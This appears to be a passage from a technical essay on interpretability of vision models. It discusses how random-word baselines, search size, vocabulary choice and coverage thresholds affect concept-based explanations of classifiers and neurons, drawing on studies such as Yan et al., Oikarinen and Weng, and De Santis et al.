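Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, asked the language model GPT-3 for phrases describing visual features that distinguish 200 bird species. CLIP measured how similar each phrase was to each photograph, and a linear classifier predicted the species from these similarities alone. The researchers then replaced the phrases with strings of one to five random English words. With 512 random strings, the classifier was as accurate as with GPT-3's phrases, and with 256 it was almost as accurate. With 64 random strings, its accuracy dropped sharply.

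Linear algebra explains the result. CLIP represents an image as a vector v of 512 numbers, and each similarity is a weighted sum of them. (This ignores a rescaling of v to a fixed length.) With 512 phrases, the similarities are s = Tv, where each row of T represents one phrase. Unless some phrase vector is a weighted sum of the others, T has an inverse, so a classifier that uses weights w on the image vector can do exactly the same with the similarities:

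w·v = w·(T⁻¹s).

The similarities therefore keep all the information in the image vector, whatever the phrases mean. An Yan and colleagues suspect that random phrases work well because their vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each adds new information. They also tried phrases that resemble one another, made of random colours followed by "wings". These did worse than the random phrases in large sets but better in small ones.

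To find good small sets, they trained a fixed number of directions to separate the species and stay close to the phrase vectors, then replaced each direction with the nearest phrase. The table compares the accuracy of these sets with that of phrases drawn at random from GPT-3's list.

| Number of phrases | Drawn at random | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.0% | 31.7% |
| 16 | 26.0% | 48.6% |
| 32 | 40.6% | 60.3% |

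With 312 chosen phrases, accuracy was 65.2%, only five points higher than with 32.

Later work confirms that accuracy is weak evidence that concepts are meaningful. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that learned concepts only marginally outperform the same number of random directions. In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), a model whose structure limits this effect still reached 75% accuracy with random concepts on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes.

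De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that even very small concept sets can be meaningless. To count the concepts a decision uses, they multiply each concept's score by its weight and find how many of the largest products, ignoring signs, make up 95% of the total. One existing method assigns each concept to certain bird species and labels it only in pictures of those species. With random words as concepts, this method nearly matched the original network while using only one or two concepts per decision. This is possible because a word applied only to pictures of one species identifies that species, whatever the word means.

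When De Santis and colleagues labelled every concept in all the pictures, accuracy fell for both real and random words, though real words did slightly better than random ones when only a few were used. They also built a method that takes its concepts from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Its real concepts outperformed random words when each decision used three to five, but the two performed similarly from about ten. A small set is therefore more convincing when it outperforms random words.

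All these experiments test classification, which is a different task from describing a cluster. Eight yes-or-no questions can separate 256 classes even if the questions are arbitrary, whereas a description has to show what the images have in common. The random-word result applies to methods that fit many weights, such as reverse probing, but much less to an explanation like "dog OR cat", which has no weights to adjust. Random words joined by OR would mostly match images outside the cluster.

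### Longer searches fit chance overlaps

With formulas, the freedom comes from how many the search can choose among, so some can match a cluster by chance. Suppose the running example had 1,200 meaningless labels, each attached to 80 of the 10,000 images at random. On average, a label would share 0.8 images with the cluster, but the best would typically share about five, for an IoU of 0.03. Joining several of the best labels with OR would raise the IoU to between 0.04 and 0.05. On new images, both the single label and the longer formula would score below 0.01.

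The same luck has less effect with more images, but it can raise a score by about the same percentage as the gain Mu and Andreas found for longer formulas. So the size of that gain alone doesn't show that longer formulas describe units better.

Ge Yan and colleagues, who derived the error margins for IoU and AUC, also worked out how a search widens them. With M candidates and n images in the union, the margin for IoU at 95% confidence is

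√(ln(2M/0.05) / (2n)).

La Rosa and Gilpin give the number of candidate formulas of length k as 3^(k−1)·V·(V−1)…(V−k+1), for V concepts and three connectives. The table uses Mu and Andreas's 1,105 concepts and a union of 120 images, as for "dog" in the running example.

| Searched | Candidates | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| One concept fixed in advance | 1 | ±0.12 |
| All single concepts | 1,105 | ±0.21 |
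| Formulas of three concepts | 12 billion | ±0.33 |
| Formulas of ten concepts | 5 × 10³⁴ | ±0.59 |

These are again worst cases. Real units have far more pixels than this cluster has images, but neighbouring pixels aren't independent, so it is hard to say what n should be.

The obvious check is to score each formula on images that the search didn't use. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend this for any evaluation of an explanation, but the main studies of formulas don't do it, so they don't show how much of the gain from longer formulas is luck. Mu and Andreas search and score on the same images and describe no separate test set for their image classifier. La Rosa and Gilpin's guarantee also applies only to the probe images they searched.

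But this supports testing on held-out images more than it supports short lists. A long formula passes that test if it keeps its score on new images, and even a single label can fail if it was chosen from a huge vocabulary.

### Does a coherent cluster need fewer concepts?

If a cluster of dogs needs one concept and a jumble needs twelve, the number of concepts measures coherence. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, let the number vary in a similar way. They predict a neuron's activation on an image as a weighted sum, such as

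w₁·P(dog) + w₂·P(pet),

where P is the probability that the image shows the concept. A greedy search adds up to ten concepts, one at a time. It stops when the next one would raise the correlation between predicted and actual activations by less than 0.02 on separate images.

With the datasets' own labels as concepts, neurons in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 needed 7.6 concepts on average, and Oikarinen and Weng take such long explanations as a sign that the neurons are polysemantic. Neurons in two vision transformers needed only 1.5 and 2.0. But the number of concepts means little without the score, because some of the transformer neurons seem to respond to one thing, while others match nothing in the vocabulary well, so adding concepts doesn't help.

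It also depends on the vocabulary. Adding "pet" cuts the running example's list from three concepts to one, while the lack of a label for vertical rails meant that one pattern was explained as a list of unrelated objects.

De Santis and colleagues give another example, ImageNet's pineapple class, which contains both peeled pineapples and pineapples growing in fields. Describing the class may take many concepts, although each picture needs only a few. The word "pineapple" would cover all the pictures, but their method doesn't allow class names as concepts. Comparing clusters under one vocabulary helps only partly, because words missing from that vocabulary may matter for some clusters and not others.

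### Several small sets can fit equally well

Even with a fixed vocabulary, more than one set may be the smallest. The running example's vocabulary could include "canine", which applies to the dogs and two foxes. Both {dog, cat} and {canine, cat} would then reach a coverage of 0.90 and a specificity above 0.70. If each of five concepts had two interchangeable words, there would be 32 equally short lists.

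An Yan and colleagues' bird experiment may be a real case. They repeated it with phrases GPT-3 had produced for ImageNet's classes instead of the bird species. Their method chose 32 of these phrases, and accuracy was 60.4%, compared with 60.3% using the bird-species phrases. ImageNet also contains birds, so the two selections may overlap.

Ge Yan and colleagues suggest resampling the probe images to find labels that fit a unit nearly as well as its best one. They draw a dataset of the same size from the probe images, allowing repeats, and find the unit's best label again. After 100 rounds, they return the most frequent labels, using just enough to account for at least 95 rounds.

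Resampling can also change the number of concepts in the best list. In the running example, "rabbit" applies to five images in the cluster and five outside it, and these counts would vary between resamples. Adding it to {dog, cat} would raise the IoU in roughly seven resamples out of ten. The best list would therefore usually have three concepts and sometimes two, so it would be unwise to give much weight to the difference between two and three.

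Concepts that often occur together can also displace each other. Suppose the vocabulary includes "collar", and collars appear on nine in ten of the dogs and cats, on eight of the ten rabbits and on four other animals outside the cluster. Suppose also that four of the rabbits with collars are in the cluster. Then "collar" applies to 85 images inside the cluster and 35 outside. Its IoU is 0.63, which makes it the best single concept, ahead of "dog" at 0.50. But the best pair is {dog, cat} at 0.69, and adding "collar" to that pair lowers the score.

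On its own, the one-concept explanation would lead a reader to think the network had grouped images by collars, which the two-concept explanation doesn't include. Editing the collars out of the images would be a better test of whether they affect the grouping than either explanation.

### What a short list leaves out

Accepting a coverage of 0.95 means ignoring the remaining 5%, which sometimes includes the images that matter most. Ge Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron that people think detects lung opacity but that actually responds to marks specific to one hospital. If instead 95% of the neuron's firing came from opacity and 5% from the marks, "lung opacity" would have excellent coverage but hide the fault.

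Oikarinen and Weng found that neuron 136 in the last block of a ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Methods that used only the highest activations missed the response to animals.

To see how much the weaker activations matter, they set this network's channels to zero one at a time and measured the change in accuracy and loss on each image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a channel most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. The half that activated it least accounted for 23%.

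The linear explanations cover the whole range of activations. CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method, uses CLIP to give each neuron one label based on its highest activations. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out images. SigLIP supplied the concept probabilities for the linear explanations, and a different SigLIP model made the predictions for both methods.

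| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Linear explanation | Average number of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 4.68 |
| ResNet-18 (Places365) | 0.22 | 0.44 | 4.25 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-100) | 0.23 | 0.50 | 6.08 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.17 | 0.35 | 1.82 |
| ViT-L/32 (ImageNet) | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.51 |

The linear explanations at least roughly double the correlation, but the number of concepts can't be the only reason. The gains are just as large in the two transformers, where the average explanation has fewer than two concepts. Fitting the whole range of activations probably explains much of the improvement. Using related models to explain and to predict also raises the score. When a CLIP model made the predictions instead, the ResNet-50 score fell from 0.38 to 0.30, still well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.17.

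The effect of length is clearer when the method stays the same. For ResNet-50, going from four concepts to five raised the correlation from 0.355 to 0.377, or from 0.296 to 0.314 with ImageNet labels as concepts. More concepts therefore predict a unit better on new images, but the fifth adds only about 0.02 to the correlation.

Even the longer explanations leave most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained, since a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in activation. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each neuron's activation with the predicted one and measured how well this preserved the network's performance. On a scale where 0 is no better than using the neuron's average activation and 1 is perfect, linear explanations scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02.

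Sometimes it is better to show the images a short list misses than to add words for them. In the running example, showing the five sofa images next to the list would be more useful than adding "sofa" or ignoring those images.

### Reporting the whole curve

Researchers can report the best score at every size instead of choosing one size. The curves below are for the running example with different vocabularies. The last row uses the 1,200 meaningless labels described above.

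| Vocabulary | Best IoU with one concept | With up to two | With up to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| With "pet" added | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| With "collar" added | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Meaningless labels only | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The first three curves level off at the same IoU, but one needs only a single concept to get there and the others need three. In this example, the vocabulary affects the number of concepts needed more than it affects the final IoU. This is true only because the original vocabulary can express "pet" by combining other labels. If no combination of labels matches the pattern, as with vertical rails, the curve will level off too low.

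Some recent studies of classifiers already publish curves of accuracy against the number of concepts. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), accuracy was reasonable with 50 concepts and nearly stopped rising at 300. On five of six datasets, the method in *AnyBottle* (2026) needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier using the same sparse-autoencoder latents. The first concepts it added raised accuracy a lot, and later ones raised it less and less.

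Random words can also reach high accuracy, though, so a curve that flattens early doesn't show that the concepts mean anything. De Santis and colleagues plot random words alongside real concepts, and the gap between the two curves is more informative than either curve alone. Scoring both on held-out images would also remove the advantage that longer formulas get from chance.

The curve leaves some problems with minimal sets unsolved. It gives one score for each size, even if several different lists reach that score, and the best list of two may not contain the best single concept, as "collar" shows. A large sparse autoencoder also has thousands of latents, so reading a curve for each one is impractical.

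For a single explanation, however, people seem able to use a plot of correctness against the number of concepts. Participants saw such a plot in the second part of the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues. One preferred 16 concepts because adding more improved correctness only slightly, and another chose 32 because that explanation was the most correct.
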